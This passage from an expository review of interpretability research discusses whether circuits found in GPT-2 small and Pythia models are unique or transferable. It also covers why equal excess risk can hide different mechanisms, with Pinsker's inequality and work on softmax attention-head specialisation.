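When an experiment passes all these checks and shows that a small set of heads and connections is enough to reproduce a behaviour, researchers often write about "the circuit" for that behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that they usually assume, without saying so, that this circuit is unique. In a small network that computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), an exhaustive search through 56 logical formulas found four that matched the network's internal states equally well.

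Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 small. They searched for a small set of connections between components that could do the "Mary and John" task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were 100% accurate. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit.

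They also found a path of three connections that was 86.7% accurate alone. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is the same pattern as with the two interchangeable heads, but in a real model, and a researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have dismissed all three.

Chen and colleagues argue that the competing circuits are all active in normal operation, and that researchers should stop treating any single one as the mechanism. It is less clear that the intact model uses them all. The search for a circuit chooses which of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 connections to keep, and optimising that many choices resembles training. Because it sets the other connections to zero, the search may also find routes that the intact model hardly uses.

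The criterion for success was loose as well, since a circuit only had to rank one name above the other. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues required circuits to reproduce either the right choice of name or the model's full output distribution. The lowest overlap between circuits was 6.4% with the first requirement and 34.0% with the second. So specifying the behaviour more precisely reduces the number of different circuits that can produce it.

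### Do circuit claims survive?

Circuits with different connections can still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied copying in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted three circuits using tokens from each of four frequency ranges and three using a mixed sample, for a total of 75. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency range shared only 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different ranges shared 36.6%.

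The small difference between those two figures was statistically reliable, but it does not establish that the models process rare and common tokens differently. Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other ranges. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also kept working when they swapped internal values between ranges. They conclude that the search picks different samples from a family of interchangeable circuits.

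A failure to find differences is convincing only if the test could have found them. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit search detected the difference. But they calculated that their comparison could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and they did not test for differences between token positions or within components.

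The same kind of transfer test can also show that mechanisms differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as prompts with an extra person or a different sentence structure. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. For some pairs of variants of the "Mary and John" task, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts in any of the three models tested. A claim about how a model does this task may therefore hold only for the sentence pattern the researchers used.

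*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing explanations across models requires accepting some ambiguity. "This head copies the name" and a list of the matrix products involved can both be correct, at different levels of detail. Two explanations conflict only if they make different predictions at the same level, so researchers have to choose the level before they compare explanations.

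These replies support claims about functions better than claims about particular parts. The evidence that Pythia copies by some common computation is fairly strong, but the list of connections from any single search is partly accidental. None of the repeated searches involved retraining, so they show only how much circuits vary within one set of weights. A different training seed could add further variation.

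### What equal risk leaves open

Excess risk measures how good a model's predictions are, and different mechanisms can produce the same predictions. Two models with zero excess risk agree on every context the data can produce, so no test of their predictions on that data can tell them apart. Wang and Murfet could distinguish models that count brackets from models that check nesting only because they had kept some sequences out of the training data.

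Two models with the same excess risk can make different predictions unless that risk is zero. For example, one model could have an excess risk of 0.10 on the first half of the positions and zero on the second half, while another has zero on the first half and 0.10 on the second. Both would average 0.05.

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far a model's predictions can be from the true probabilities on average:

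$$\mathbb{E}_X\left[\text{TV}(p, q)\right] \le \sqrt{R/2}.$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of tokens. With an excess risk of 0.02, the average distance is at most 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for a rare subtask. Since no subtask can have a negative excess risk,

$$R_k \le \frac{R}{w_k}.$$

To guarantee a risk below 0.1 on a subtask that covers 1% of positions, the overall figure would have to be below 0.001.

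A real model can lose a skill with little change in its overall loss. When Wang ablated GPT-2 small's five induction heads, the loss on the second copy of a random sequence rose from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, while the loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.09 nats.

Wang's copying measure has the same weakness as the token-loss difference. It is 17.2 nats for the intact Pythia-160m and 12.4 for GPT-2 small, although Pythia-160m copies far worse, with a loss of 7.3 nats on the second copy compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 small. Pythia-160m scores higher only because its loss on the first copy is 24.6 nats.

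Even on synthetic data, an excess risk that stays above zero doesn't show that a model lacks some component or needs more training. The architecture may be unable to do better. Let $q^*$ be the best prediction that an architecture can represent. Then

$$R(q) = \underbrace{L(q^*) - L(p)}_{\text{limit of the architecture}} + \underbrace{L(q) - L(q^*)}_{\text{left to learn}}.$$

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model in which several heads have to extract a signal from one token in a sequence whose other tokens are pure noise. The model averages the heads' outputs equally. During training, the heads first learn the same average direction and only later specialise. Heads that remain redundant keep adding noise because softmax can't switch them off. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax generally can't reach the Bayes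 risk in this setting, but a version that normalises all the heads together can.

When an intervention changes only the data or the loss, comparison with a control run remains fair because both runs use the same architecture and so have the same limit on how low their risk can go. An intervention that changes the attention function can change that limit. A lower final risk may then mean only that the new architecture can represent a better solution, even if neither model has learned the best solution it can represent.
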